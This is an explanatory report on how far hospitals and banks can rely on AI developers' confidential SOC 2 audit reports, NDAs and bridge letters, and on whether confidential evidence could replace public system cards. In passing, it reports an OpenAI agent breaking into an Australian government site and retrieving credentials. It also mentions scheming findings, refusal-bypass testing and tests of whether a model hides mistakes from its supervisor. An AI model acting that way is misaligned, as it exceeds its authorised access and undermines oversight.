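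The hospital needs OpenAI's written consent before it shows the report to anyone outside the hospital and its affiliates. Many NDAs make an exception for lawyers and other professional advisers, but this one doesn't. A large bank can rely on its own experts, but a small hospital that pays an outside firm to assess its suppliers must either get consent or keep the report to itself and ask the firm general questions, such as how serious a late account closure usually is. The clause is therefore hardest on the customers who most need help reading an audit report. OpenAI could fix this at little risk by letting customers share the report with advisers who accept the same duty of confidentiality.

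The same clause prohibits the hospital from giving the report to a journalist. The hospital can still point the journalist to OpenAI's public certificate, or say that it has decided not to use OpenAI, as long as it doesn't reveal what it read in the report.

A regulator with the legal power to demand the report can get it from the hospital. The hospital must warn OpenAI beforehand if the law allows, and must give reasonable help, at OpenAI's expense, if OpenAI wants to contest the demand. If a regulator asks for the report without legally requiring it, the hospital needs OpenAI's consent to share it, or could suggest that the regulator ask OpenAI. Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who discloses more than the terms allow, although the terms don't mention those laws.

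The duty of secrecy doesn't cover information that is already public, that the hospital already knew, that it properly received from someone else, or that it worked out for itself. If the hospital's own tests show that conversations it deleted are still there, these terms let it tell anyone, even if the SOC 2 report describes the same fault. But if another customer broke its promise and posted the report online, the hospital would still seem to be bound, because the information became public through a breach.

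OpenAI may enforce the terms as if it were a party to them, so it could sue the hospital directly over a report that the hospital got from Salesforce. OpenAI's only commitment in return concerns the costs of contesting a legal demand. It doesn't promise, for example, to tell readers if the report turns out to be wrong. The terms also have no end date, though there seems to be little reason to keep a 2025 table of account closures secret in 2040. The NDA that Losey signed had a seven-year limit.

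These conditions seem to be a template. Salesforce also passes on Microsoft's SOC 2 report for Azure OpenAI, under almost identical terms that name Microsoft instead of OpenAI. A Salesforce customer therefore needs to know whether its data goes to OpenAI or Microsoft to tell which report to read.

Copies that come through an intermediary can also be old. Salesforce's copy of the OpenAI report covers January to June 2025, a year behind the one on OpenAI's own portal. The Azure OpenAI report's coverage ends in March 2025. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* describes a five-day test of OpenAI's systems in December 2023, and Salesforce posted it almost a year later. The summary gives the scope of the test and the kinds of tests performed, but no findings. It refers readers to the SOC 2 report for an outside view of how OpenAI deals with weaknesses. A hospital with its own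 OpenAI account should get its documents from OpenAI.

### The auditor's own restriction

Auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to informed readers to prevent misunderstanding, and OpenAI can't lift that restriction by consenting to wider sharing. If OpenAI let a hospital customer show the report to a journalist, the journalist still wouldn't be one of the auditor's intended readers and would have weak grounds for relying on the auditor's opinion.

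In other cases the contract restricts sharing more than the auditor does. The intended readers of a SOC 2 report include regulators and accountants who work for a customer, but under the terms on Salesforce's site, the hospital can't simply give the report to either of them.

Microsoft treats the two restrictions separately. Its customers accept an NDA, and Microsoft says the AICPA's requirements are why they also need a subscription or a free trial to download a SOC 2 report. A trial account shows some connection with the service, but it is a poor test of whether someone understands an audit report, because a person can open an account without knowing what a carve-out is.

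A company can publish its SOC 2 report without requiring an NDA, as METR has done on its website. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the security of the platform on which METR runs its evaluations, not the results of those evaluations. Publication carried less risk for METR than it might for a large developer, because a Type 1 report has no table of failed tests. Still, anyone can read the full description of how METR protects the material developers entrust to it, without requesting access. Developers could publish at least their Type 1 reports in the same way, perhaps with a few technical details removed.

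### What each developer offers

The table shows what seven developers offered in late 2026. All of it concerns security, privacy or management processes.

| Developer | Open to anyone | Through an account, a request or an NDA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, SOC 3 report, table of products and audits | SOC 2 Type 2 report to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | List of credentials, Texas state certification | SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents |
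| Google | List of services its SOC 2 report covers, timetable of reports, names of its auditors | SOC 2 Type 2 reports, bridge letters |
| Microsoft | Lists of services its SOC 2 reports cover | SOC 2 Type 2 reports, bridge letters, letters about penetration tests |
| Mistral | Statement that it meets SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701 | Compliance reports |
| xAI | Security questionnaire about Grok, its chatbot | Details of its certifications and data governance |
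| Meta | No audit report found for its AI models | None found |

OpenAI publishes the most among the specialist AI companies. It has a public SOC 3 report, according to StackPosture's tracker page *OpenAI*, last checked in June 2026. OpenAI's product table also lists approvals under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, but these apply to separate government versions of ChatGPT and the API, so a hospital that buys the ordinary version can't rely on them.

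Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products, and asks customers to request copies through its portal. A reseller has publicly posted the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026). Texas has certified Claude at Level 2 until April 2029. The document states that Claude's business version and its API run in an environment covered by Anthropic's SOC 2 audit. It contains no test results, so the public can see that Texas approved the service but not what the assessors found.

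Google is unusual in naming its auditors, Ernst & Young and Coalfire, on a public page. The services listed under its SOC 2 reports include Gemini Enterprise and the platform companies use to build on Google's generative models, but not the consumer Gemini app.

The French developer Mistral tells customers to request its reports through its Trust Center. According to *Mistral AI*, a page on the tracker Europe Alternatives, readers have to make a request even to see the scope and dates of the ISO certificate. That is hard to justify, since a certificate has no details that would help an attacker.

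xAI asks for the NDA at the start. In xAI's *Security*, the company says that it complies with SOC 2 Type 2 and that customers with a signed NDA can consult its Trust Center. The public can at least read the questionnaire behind Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), in which xAI answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about its controls for Grok. Those answers are a self-assessment.

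Meta offers its newest Muse models through an API that is still in public preview, and a search found no audit report or trust portal for it. Meta displays SOC and ISO marks on a page for business customers, but they apply to its virtual-reality services, which it stopped selling in February 2026. The lack of a report matters less for Llama, Meta's older family of models, because anyone can download the weights. A hospital that runs Llama on its own servers doesn't send its records to Meta. If it rents the servers, it needs a report from the company that owns them.

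### Models sold through a cloud provider

Customers often buy a model through a cloud provider, so the name on the website doesn't always show whose audit report applies. They can best tell by checking which company runs the model and handles the data.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude through two services. AWS runs the model on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS's SOC and ISO reports apply. Anthropic runs it on Claude Platform on AWS, and AWS warns that its own audit reports don't cover that service and leaves customers to do their own checks. The hospital would reach both services through its AWS account, so it could easily download the wrong report. AWS publishes its SOC 3 report and gives customers the others through AWS Artifact, but the hospital has to get the reports for Claude Platform from Anthropic's portal.

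Even on Bedrock, AWS's report may not be enough. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, the security research firm Securosis pointed out that Bedrock customers could use them only if they agreed to share data with the models' provider, Anthropic. Securosis quotes AWS's warning that this data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". An audit of AWS can't show what happens to patient records after they leave, so the hospital would need Anthropic's report too. AWS's comparison of the two services lists only AWS as a processor of data on Bedrock, so a customer who read nothing else would not learn about the data sharing.

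Microsoft sells models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Azure OpenAI customers get Microsoft's report through the company's Service Trust Portal. Customers buy Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, but Anthropic says in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it runs the model and is the data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers choose between two versions, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", both operated by Anthropic. In the Azure version, prompts and answers stay on Microsoft's infrastructure, including any that Anthropic's safety systems flag for review. Anthropic keeps billing data, identifiers and safety filter scores on its own systems. A hospital that chooses this version should therefore read Anthropic's report for the service and Microsoft's for the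 servers it runs on. It should also check that Anthropic's report covers Foundry, because Anthropic's general list of credentials gives Claude for Work and Anthropic's own API as examples but doesn't mention Foundry.

### Non-public results of model-safety evaluations

A search of public pages in late 2026 found no developer that offers its customers non-public results of model-safety evaluations. The only item about model behaviour on the public part of OpenAI's portal is a link to a public research post on catching misbehaviour in reasoning models. OpenAI tells business customers that independent third parties carry out "red team and adversarial assessments", but this refers to tests of its infrastructure. Microsoft's portal has an AI category with documents on its approach to compliance, security and privacy in products such as Copilot.

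The audit report behind an AIUC-1 certificate comes closest to third-party audit evidence shared confidentially with customers. ElevenLabs holds a certificate, so its customers may be able to see test results for the certified voice agent, but not for the underlying model in other uses.

Developers probably share confidential safety results rarely or case by case. They advertise their SOC 2 reports prominently because these help to win customers, and they would have the same reason to advertise confidential safety results if they routinely offered them. Some private sharing may still happen, since a portal can hold documents that outsiders can't see listed, and a bank that spends millions on a model could probably negotiate a confidential briefing on its risks. An ordinary hospital that wants evidence about a model's dosing errors has to rely on the public system card and its own tests, unless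 it can persuade the developer to show it more.

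## How far a customer can rely on a report it did not commission

Suppose the hospital gets the developer's SOC 2 report and finds an unqualified opinion and no exceptions. To conclude that patient records are safe with the developer, the hospital's security team has to assume that the audit covered the product the hospital uses, that the developer's controls are strict enough, that the events the auditor tested are typical of the rest, that nothing important has changed since, and that the auditor was competent and free to report problems. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right. All of them concern security, so even if they are all right, the team still doesn't know whether the model gets doses right.

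### Scope, and how strict the controls are

Scope is the easiest of these to check. OpenAI's announcement of its SOC 2 report for January to June 2025 listed the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Team. It didn't list ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI now includes in scope. A hospital that bought ChatGPT for Healthcare and read only the older report would have read about other products. Much of the report would still apply if those products share servers and staff with the healthcare version, but the hospital would have to guess whether they do.

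A customer will find it harder to tell whether the controls are strict enough. Developers write their own controls, and the auditor tests whether they followed those controls. Suppose one developer promises to close departing employees' accounts on their last day, and the auditor finds two that stayed open for nine days. Another promises to close them within 30 days, and the auditor finds no exceptions. The second developer's report shows fewer exceptions, but more of its former employees can probably still log in.

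The auditor must judge whether the controls are good enough to meet the AICPA's criteria, and so should object to an absurdly lax rule. But the criteria don't set a number of days, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether 30 days is acceptable. A customer should therefore read what each important control requires before looking at the result.

### What a sample can show

Auditors rarely check every event. If 400 people left the developer during the year, the auditor might pick 25 of them at random and find that the company closed all 25 accounts on time. (The sample sizes here are illustrative, since auditors choose their own.)

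Let *p* be the share of all 400 accounts that the company closed late. The chance that one randomly picked account was closed on time is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 were is roughly (1 − *p*)^25. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 28%, so the auditor could easily miss a control that fails one time in twenty. If *p* is 11%, the chance falls to about 5%. Twenty-five clean results therefore put an upper limit of about 11% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

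The limit for *n* clean results is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 60 clean results, the limit is about 5%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in your head.

The limit rises quickly once the auditor finds any failures:

| Exceptions found | Highest failure rate consistent with 25 events | Highest failure rate consistent with 60 events |
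|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 11% | about 5% |
| 1 | about 18% | about 8% |
| 2 | about 23% | about 10% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate is probably well below them. Still, with 400 departures, about 40 accounts could have stayed open too long without the auditor seeing one. That may be acceptable if the accounts gave access to nothing important, but it is much less so if a thief could have used any one of them to copy patient records.

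A small sample is sometimes better evidence than the table suggests. If only 40 people left and the auditor checked 25 of them, probably no more than two of the other 15 accounts were late. An automatic control may need only one or two tests, since software that refuses a login without a second password should keep doing so as long as nobody changes the settings.

In other cases the sample is worse evidence. The formula assumes random picks from a complete list, and the company usually supplies the list. If the personnel department forgot to record a group of contractors who left in March, the auditor can't pick them. Some tests don't involve a sample. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that a rushed report may lean too heavily on inquiry, meaning the auditor asked the company's staff whether a control worked and accepted their answer. The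 table shows how the auditor did each test, so a customer can look for rows where inquiry was the only test.

The same arithmetic is a reason to be wary of a table with no exceptions. Suppose the auditor tests 40 controls on 25 events each, and each control fails independently one time in 200, a good record for manual work. The chance of finding no failures in those 1,000 events is less than 1%. So a large company with many manual controls should usually have a few exceptions. If it has none, its staff may be unusually careful, most of its controls may be automatic, or the auditor may not have looked very hard. The lawyers' commentary in Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* similarly advises readers to question a record of zero incidents across dozens of organisations rather than be reassured by it.

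### How a report ages

On 23 June 2026, the only OpenAI report Salesforce offered still covered January to June 2025. No newer report could exist yet, because the next audit period, July 2025 to June 2026, had another week to run. A customer who read the report that day learned how the controls had worked 12 to 18 months earlier.

This is normal for a company that orders one report a year. Google takes about two months to issue each report. If a developer with yearly reports takes as long, the audited period will have ended two months before each report appears and 14 months before the next one replaces it. Google's quarterly schedule keeps the gap between two and five months. Quarterly reports must cost more, but they seem worth the money for a company whose products change every few months.

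The period a report covers can also be too short. In three months, the auditor has fewer departures to sample, and a control that operates once a year, such as a full test of the backups, may not operate at all. One anonymous forum poster, who claimed to have reviewed an early OpenAI report, said it covered only security and only the three months to the end of 2023, and thought the controls very light. This is weak evidence, since nobody else seems to have confirmed it, although it would fit with a young company building up its audits. If the poster was right, OpenAI's coverage has grown from three months and one category to twelve months and four categories.

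Customers often ask for a bridge letter to cover the time since the last report. TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, a template for buyers, lists this request first among its questions. The developer's management writes the letter and so decides which changes count as material. Management may also not know about a control that stopped working after that report, since finding such failures is part of the auditor's job.

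A bridge letter is reasonable evidence for a gap of two or three months after a year-long audit, because the hospital only has to assume that a system which worked for twelve months kept working a little longer. In June 2026, a letter bridging the gap since OpenAI's previous report would have had to cover almost twelve months, twice as long as the audit period.

The hospital can learn more from the letter by asking specific questions. Mondaq's lawyers suggest asking about new infrastructure, a new security team, new suppliers and new risks. "Has the company moved any patient data to a new cloud provider since 30 June?" is harder to answer vaguely than a question about material changes. The hospital can also cite a signed answer if it turns out to be false. The public part of OpenAI's portal doesn't mention a bridge letter, so the hospital would have to request one.

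### Who did the audit, and who paid for it

The developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee, and can choose someone else next year. It wants an unqualified opinion because it can't easily sell to hospitals and banks without one. The auditor wants to keep the client. Customers have no part in the arrangement, although the report exists mainly for them.

Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and several things limit the conflict of interest. An accountant who signs a false opinion can lose their licence and their reputation. A large firm with thousands of clients depends little on any one of them. Customers can also refuse a poor report, which makes it worthless to the company that paid for it, but each customer who files a report unread weakens this check for the others.

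The conflict becomes more serious when a software vendor stands between the company and its auditor. Dozens of vendors now sell tools that automatically collect evidence for SOC 2 audits, and many of them refer their clients to accounting firms. According to the Journal of Accountancy, some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, and some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. Most of the vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so they have built networks of firms that can. These firms are often small and sometimes have operations overseas. A small firm that gets most of its clients from one vendor risks losing that business if it annoys the vendor by finding too many problems.

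The AICPA's code of conduct addresses several of these arrangements. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains that the auditor must set the examination fee. If the vendor sells the audit as part of a package and controls the price, the auditor's independence may be impaired. Other problems include a vendor's right to sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, a deadline that ignores how much evidence the auditor needs, and a contract that makes the auditor pay the vendor for access to evidence. Advertising that guarantees a "clean audit" may also breach the code, even if the vendor placed it. If safeguards can't fix a serious threat, the auditor should turn down the work.

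A customer can't see any of these contracts, but it can find the auditor's name in the report, look up whether the firm is licensed, and ask the developer whether a vendor referred the auditor or set the fee. It can also judge the report by how well it fits the developer. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some of the high-volume firms are identical apart from the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, makes similar complaints. Both men's firms compete with the cheap ones. The vendors reply, correctly, that they make SOC 2 cheaper and easier to get. Automatically collected evidence may well also be more accurate than a folder of screenshots.

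Accountants check the work of other firms in their profession through peer review. Firms in the AICPA's programme have a review once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026, the AICPA warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough to detect a firm that copies its work from client to client. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that a reviewer who sees signs of elevated risk, such as audits that finish implausibly fast, may pull several engagements, often about five, and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for different clients, the work doesn't meet the profession's standards.

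The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews directly in June 2026. This should help, but slowly, because a firm last reviewed in early 2026 may not be reviewed under the closer procedure until 2029. Until then, a customer who asks for the firm's peer review result, as the Journal of Accountancy recommends to companies choosing an auditor, will get the result of the older, weaker procedure.

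### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused one of these vendors, Delve, of selling fake compliance. The writer is a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million with backing from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company Delve made up evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. It also alleges that the supposedly American auditors were Indian "certification mills" that operated through empty US companies and approved the reports without doing the work. Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which takes the accuser's side, says that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, with the same typo.

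Delve's founders deny the allegations. In a video on 3 April, they called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

Delve's founders removed auditing firms they considered substandard from their network and offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, of TechCrunch's reporting. One founder, Karun Kaushik, admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Y Combinator removed the company from its directory, and the other founder, Selin Kocalar, described the removal as parting ways. Wemoral mentions a class action, but a search in late 2026 found no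 confirmation of it and no ruling by a court or regulator on the allegations.

The concessions suggest that some of the audits were poor, but they don't show that Delve committed fraud. Its defence about templates is partly convincing, because two companies that buy the same tool will often have identically worded policies. But a template shouldn't produce the same evidence. If two companies' reports contain the same test results for different employees on different systems, somebody probably didn't run the tests.

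The clients Inc. names are start-ups that sell AI products, including Lovable, whose tool writes software, and the dictation company Wispr Flow. They have said they are moving to Delve's competitors. None is a large model developer, so the affair is a bigger concern for a hospital that buys a finished AI product from a young company than for one that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Customers could not easily have noticed any copying. A bank with 200 suppliers might receive several reports from the same auditor and see that they match, but a hospital with one such supplier would have nothing to compare. It couldn't easily ask to see a neighbouring hospital's report either, because confidentiality terms like those on Salesforce's site don't allow customers to show each other reports. The comparison Wemoral describes depended on a leak. Developers and vendors could reduce this problem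 without publishing anything by letting customers under the same terms discuss the reports with each other.

### What financial supervisors accept

European financial rules don't let a bank depend on such reports indefinitely for its most important systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy from suppliers. An AI model that a bank uses over the internet would normally be covered. The strictest rules apply when the service supports a "critical or important function", so a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications must meet more requirements than one that uses it to draft greetings for clients.

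The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024). The text in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* lists four methods for checking a supplier:

- an audit by the bank's own internal auditors or by a third party it appoints;
- a pooled audit or pooled testing, which the bank organises with other customers of the same supplier;
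- a certification by a third party;
- an audit report that the supplier makes available, such as a SOC 2 report.

The words "where appropriate" apply to the last three methods but not to the bank's own audit. When the European Commission adopted the rules, it explained that firms "shall" use their own auditors or an appointed third party, whereas they "can" use certifications and pooled audits where appropriate. Under the regulation, a firm "shall not over time rely solely" on certifications or on the supplier's audit reports, but the regulation doesn't define "over time". A bank could presumably rely on OpenAI's SOC 2 report in its first year, but it would need a plan for checking OpenAI in some other way later.

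A bank may rely on a report only if it makes sure that the report is up to date and covers the systems and key controls the bank depends on, and if it keeps a contractual right to carry out its own audits. Mondaq's *Third party management pursuant DORA*, a legal commentary, adds that firms can negotiate for extra audits when new risks appear or the supplier's operations change materially. For a bank that uses an AI developer, these extra audits could cover the gap between yearly reports.

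A pooled audit avoids several weaknesses of a report that somebody else commissioned. If ten banks use the same developer, they can hire one auditor together. The banks choose the auditor, pay the fee and decide what it tests, so the auditor has no reason to please the developer. They can have it check 60 departures instead of 25, or send testers to attack the system that holds their loan files. Ten banks also have more bargaining power than one, and the developer hosts one team of auditors instead of ten.

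The difficulties are practical. The banks have to agree on a scope, share the cost, and accept that competitors will read the same findings. The developer has to admit people it didn't choose, which it may resist where its defences or model weights are involved. A hospital isn't subject to DORA, but a group of hospitals could negotiate the same right by contract.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU supervisory agency, took a similar position before DORA. Its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing let banks use certificates and suppliers' audit reports, but not rely on these alone over time for critical functions. DORA now covers information and communication technology services, so the EBA (2025) has proposed replacement guidelines that focus on other services. DLA Piper (2026) expected the final version by April 2026 but thought it might be late, and predicted that firms would have about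 two years to update their contracts. For an AI model, a European bank should usually look to DORA first.

US bank regulators leave more to the bank's judgment. Their guidance has no equivalent of the rule against relying only on certificates and suppliers' reports over time. A US bank could therefore decide that a developer's SOC 2 report is enough for a low-risk use, as long as it can explain the decision to an examiner.

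### Who can sue if a report is wrong

Suppose the auditor reports that the developer closed every departing employee's account on time, but one stayed open, a former employee logs in through it, and the hospital's records leak. The hospital's clearest claim is against the developer. If the developer promised in the contract to restrict access to the records, the hospital can sue for breach without proving anything about the audit. Many contracts cap the damages, often at an amount linked to what the customer paid, which could be far less than the cost of telling every patient about the leak. If the developer knowingly gave the hospital a false report or bridge letter, the hospital may also have a claim for fraud.

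A claim against the auditor is harder, because the auditor's contract is with the developer. American states differ on whether a reader without a contract can sue an auditor for negligence. New York courts generally require the reader to have had dealings with the auditor that come close to a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, whose Supreme Court held in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) that readers have no general right to sue auditors for negligence. The court did allow people whom the auditor specifically intended to influence to sue for negligent misrepresentation.

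That case concerned financial statements, so whether it applies to a SOC 2 report is uncertain. The auditor's restriction on who may read the report might help the hospital, because addressing the report to the developer's customers is some evidence that the auditor meant to influence them. A journalist or patient who obtained the report could not make that argument. An auditor who knowingly lied could be liable to more people than one who was careless.

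The hospital would also have to show that it relied on the report. That is difficult if its security team never opened it, or if the report covered another product or a period that ended months before the leak. An auditor would also point to any exceptions in the table that should have worried the hospital.

A customer may also be sued. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability and regulatory exposure. Patients whose records leaked could bring claims against the hospital under state law, and HHS could investigate whether the hospital had assessed the risk properly. The SOC 2 report would help the hospital show it had taken care, particularly if someone there had read the report, written down the gaps and asked the developer about them.

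## Whether confidential evidence can replace a public system card

The documents that customers already get in confidence from AI developers cannot replace a public system card, because they cover different things. A hospital whose security team has read a developer's SOC 2 report, for example, knows more about how that developer protects data than almost any member of the public does. Relying on such documents is the simplest way for a developer to give its evidence only to customers. The developer might reasonably prefer this to publishing a system card, which takes staff time, gives critics material to quote and reaches many people who will never buy anything.

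### One system card and one SOC 2 report

OpenAI published a system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. It has since published cards for newer models, but this one came out during the period covered by a SOC 2 report, January to June 2025, and OpenAI has made the scope of that report public. The right-hand column shows only what the published scope includes, because the auditor's findings are confidential.

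| Topic | System card for o3 and o4-mini | Published scope of the SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open customers' records | No audit of access controls | Included, under security and confidentiality |
| Keeping the service running | Not a topic of the card | Included, under availability |
| Personal information | A statement that OpenAI filters training data to reduce it | Included for the audited products, under privacy |
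| Invented facts | Error rates on a test with questions about people | Not among the four categories |
| Harmful requests, and prompts designed to get round refusals | Test results for each model | Not among the four categories |
| Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Test results, and OpenAI's conclusion that neither model reached its "High" risk threshold | Not among the four categories |
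| Scheming | Findings from Apollo | Not among the four categories |
| Sources of training data | A few broad kinds | Not among the four categories |

Personal information is the only topic in both columns, but the card covers what went into the model, while the audit covers what happens to customers' data afterwards. According to the card, when OpenAI asked the models factual questions about people, o3 invented something in 33% of cases and o4-mini in 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. A question about a public figure is very different from a dose in a discharge summary, but a hospital that saw these rates would probably test its summariser more thoroughly.

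The card has nothing comparable on whether a former employee could still open a patient's file. It also consists mostly of OpenAI's own tests, with shorter contributions from outside groups. OpenAI told the OECD that it reports these groups' findings "where possible and relevant".

The hospital couldn't learn how the model behaves from a longer or stricter SOC 2 report. A serious proposal to replace public system cards therefore has to include a new confidential card that covers each model's behaviour in more detail than today's public ones.

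### The case for a confidential card

The argument for it has three premises:

1. Developers would be more candid in a document that only customers under NDA can read.
2. Customers are skilled readers, who would make better use of the details than the public does.
3. Customers would buy less from developers with bad results, which would give developers a reason to improve their models and to disclose how they perform.

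If all of these are true, a developer could stop publishing system cards without making the world less safe. The argument fails if any of them is false, because candid results don't help readers who can't interpret them, and skilled readers make no difference if the developer loses nothing when they are alarmed.

### Whether an NDA makes developers candid

Developers tend to write vaguely for the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve AI companies' public policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Lawyers often prefer such phrases when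 they expect journalists and courts to read every line.

An NDA would help with that kind of vagueness. It wouldn't help if the company is vague because it hasn't yet decided what it would do, and the scores don't show which reason applies.

SOC 2 reports list exceptions that the public SOC 3 report leaves out, which gives some support to the premise that confidentiality makes disclosure more candid. But SOC 2 reports are probably candid more because an auditor writes the list of exceptions than because the reports are shared under an NDA. Bridge letters, which management writes, can be just as confidential but much less informative. A confidential system card written by the developer would be more like a bridge letter than a SOC 2 report.

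Public documents can also be candid. OpenAI voluntarily published the finding that o3 invented facts about twice as often as the model before it, and the press reported it.

OpenAI's private account of one recent incident was less complete than its public one. In June 2026, one of its agents got into an Australian government website. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the site to say it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Eighteen days later, it published an apology saying that the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). OpenAI may have learned more in between, and the agency was a victim, not a customer reading under an NDA. Still, the case doesn't support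 the idea that developers give a full account in private and publish only part of it.

The case for confidential evidence is strongest for details that a developer can't safely publish, such as the exact prompts that got past a filter. A customer who builds on the model could use these details to add protections. But the developer can share them in a confidential supplement and keep the public card. To justify withdrawing the card, the developer would have to show that publishing it makes the supplement less candid, and it is hard to see why it would.

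### Whether customers are the right readers

A large bank employs statisticians and security analysts, so it is more likely than most people to spot a badly designed test. But that expertise doesn't necessarily extend to model safety. An analyst who can read a table of access controls may not be able to tell whether a test of a model's ability to help with virology was hard enough to be informative.

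A customer under an NDA also can't publish some of the most useful comparisons between companies. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, made 780 judgments, one for each company on each criterion. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each, so a company that thinks it deserved a better score can point to the mistake. They also compared the twelve documents and found that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. And they found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. A hospital that had accepted terms like those on Salesforce's site could make such comparisons for its own purchases but couldn't publish them.

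Replacing the public system card with a confidential one would also hurt customers. A hospital with no staff who understand biological risk can currently read what outside specialists say about a public card. With a confidential card, the hospital would get a longer document but less outside help in interpreting it.

Specialists could still scrutinize a confidential card if developers invited them to read it, or if customers jointly hired them, as European banks can for a pooled audit. Both arrangements would help, but a developer that chooses its critics can stop inviting the ones it dislikes, and specialists hired by customers will look for the harms that worry customers.

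### Whether silence would count against a developer

A well-known economic argument supports the third premise. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how buyers can get sellers to reveal everything without a law requiring it. Economists call this result "unravelling". Grossman's paper was about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom's was about good and bad news.

Suppose five developers sell medical summarisers that put a wrong dose into 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of summaries. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it. Hospitals know the range but not which developer has which rate.

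If all five developers stay silent, hospitals expect an error rate of 3% from each. The developers with rates of 1% and 2% are better than that, so they publish. Hospitals now know that a silent developer has a rate of 3%, 4% or 5%, which averages 4%, so the developer with 3% also publishes. That leaves two silent developers with an average of 4.5%, so the one with 4% publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but every hospital can work out that its rate is 5%.

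The same reasoning works for any number of developers. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and all developers below some level *t* stay silent. Buyers then expect a quality of *t*/2 from a silent developer. A developer just below *t* can almost double the quality buyers expect from it by disclosing, so it does, and the silent group shrinks. This continues until only the worst developer stays silent.

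The result would support replacing the public system card, because customers who treat silence as a bad sign could get a full confidential card from every developer. Something similar has happened in information security. Business customers expect a SOC 2 report and are suspicious of a supplier without one, and most large developers now have one.

The search described earlier found no developer that offers customers non-public safety results, although in theory the developer with the best results should be eager to share them. Several of the conditions that this theory assumes don't hold for model safety.

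Disclosure has to place little burden on developers. If the burden is *c*, measured on the same scale as quality, a developer discloses only when its quality minus *c* exceeds *t*/2, the average quality of the silent group, and that group stops shrinking at *t* = 2*c*. A burden equal to 10% of the range of quality keeps the worst 20% of developers silent. For a safety test, the burden includes an outside tester's fee and the risk that the details help an attacker or a competitor.

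Buyers also have to know that the developer has a result to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, worked out in 1985 what happens when they don't. If *r* is the chance that a developer has run the test, the developers that stay silent are those with results below

*t* = (√(1 − *r*) − (1 − *r*)) / *r*.

When *r* is 50%, a developer whose result is in the worst 41% can withhold it and pass for one that never ran the test. Even when *r* is 90%, a developer in the worst 24% can do this. Hospitals know that any serious supplier can get a SOC 2 report, so they are suspicious of one that doesn't provide it. They don't have the same expectation for, say, a test of whether a model hides its mistakes from the person supervising it, because there is no standard list of safety tests that every developer has to run.

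The theory also assumes that developers can withhold a result but not misrepresent it. In practice, a developer that tests its own model can choose the prompts, settings and version, so the hospital may learn little from an accurate figure if it comes from a favourable test.

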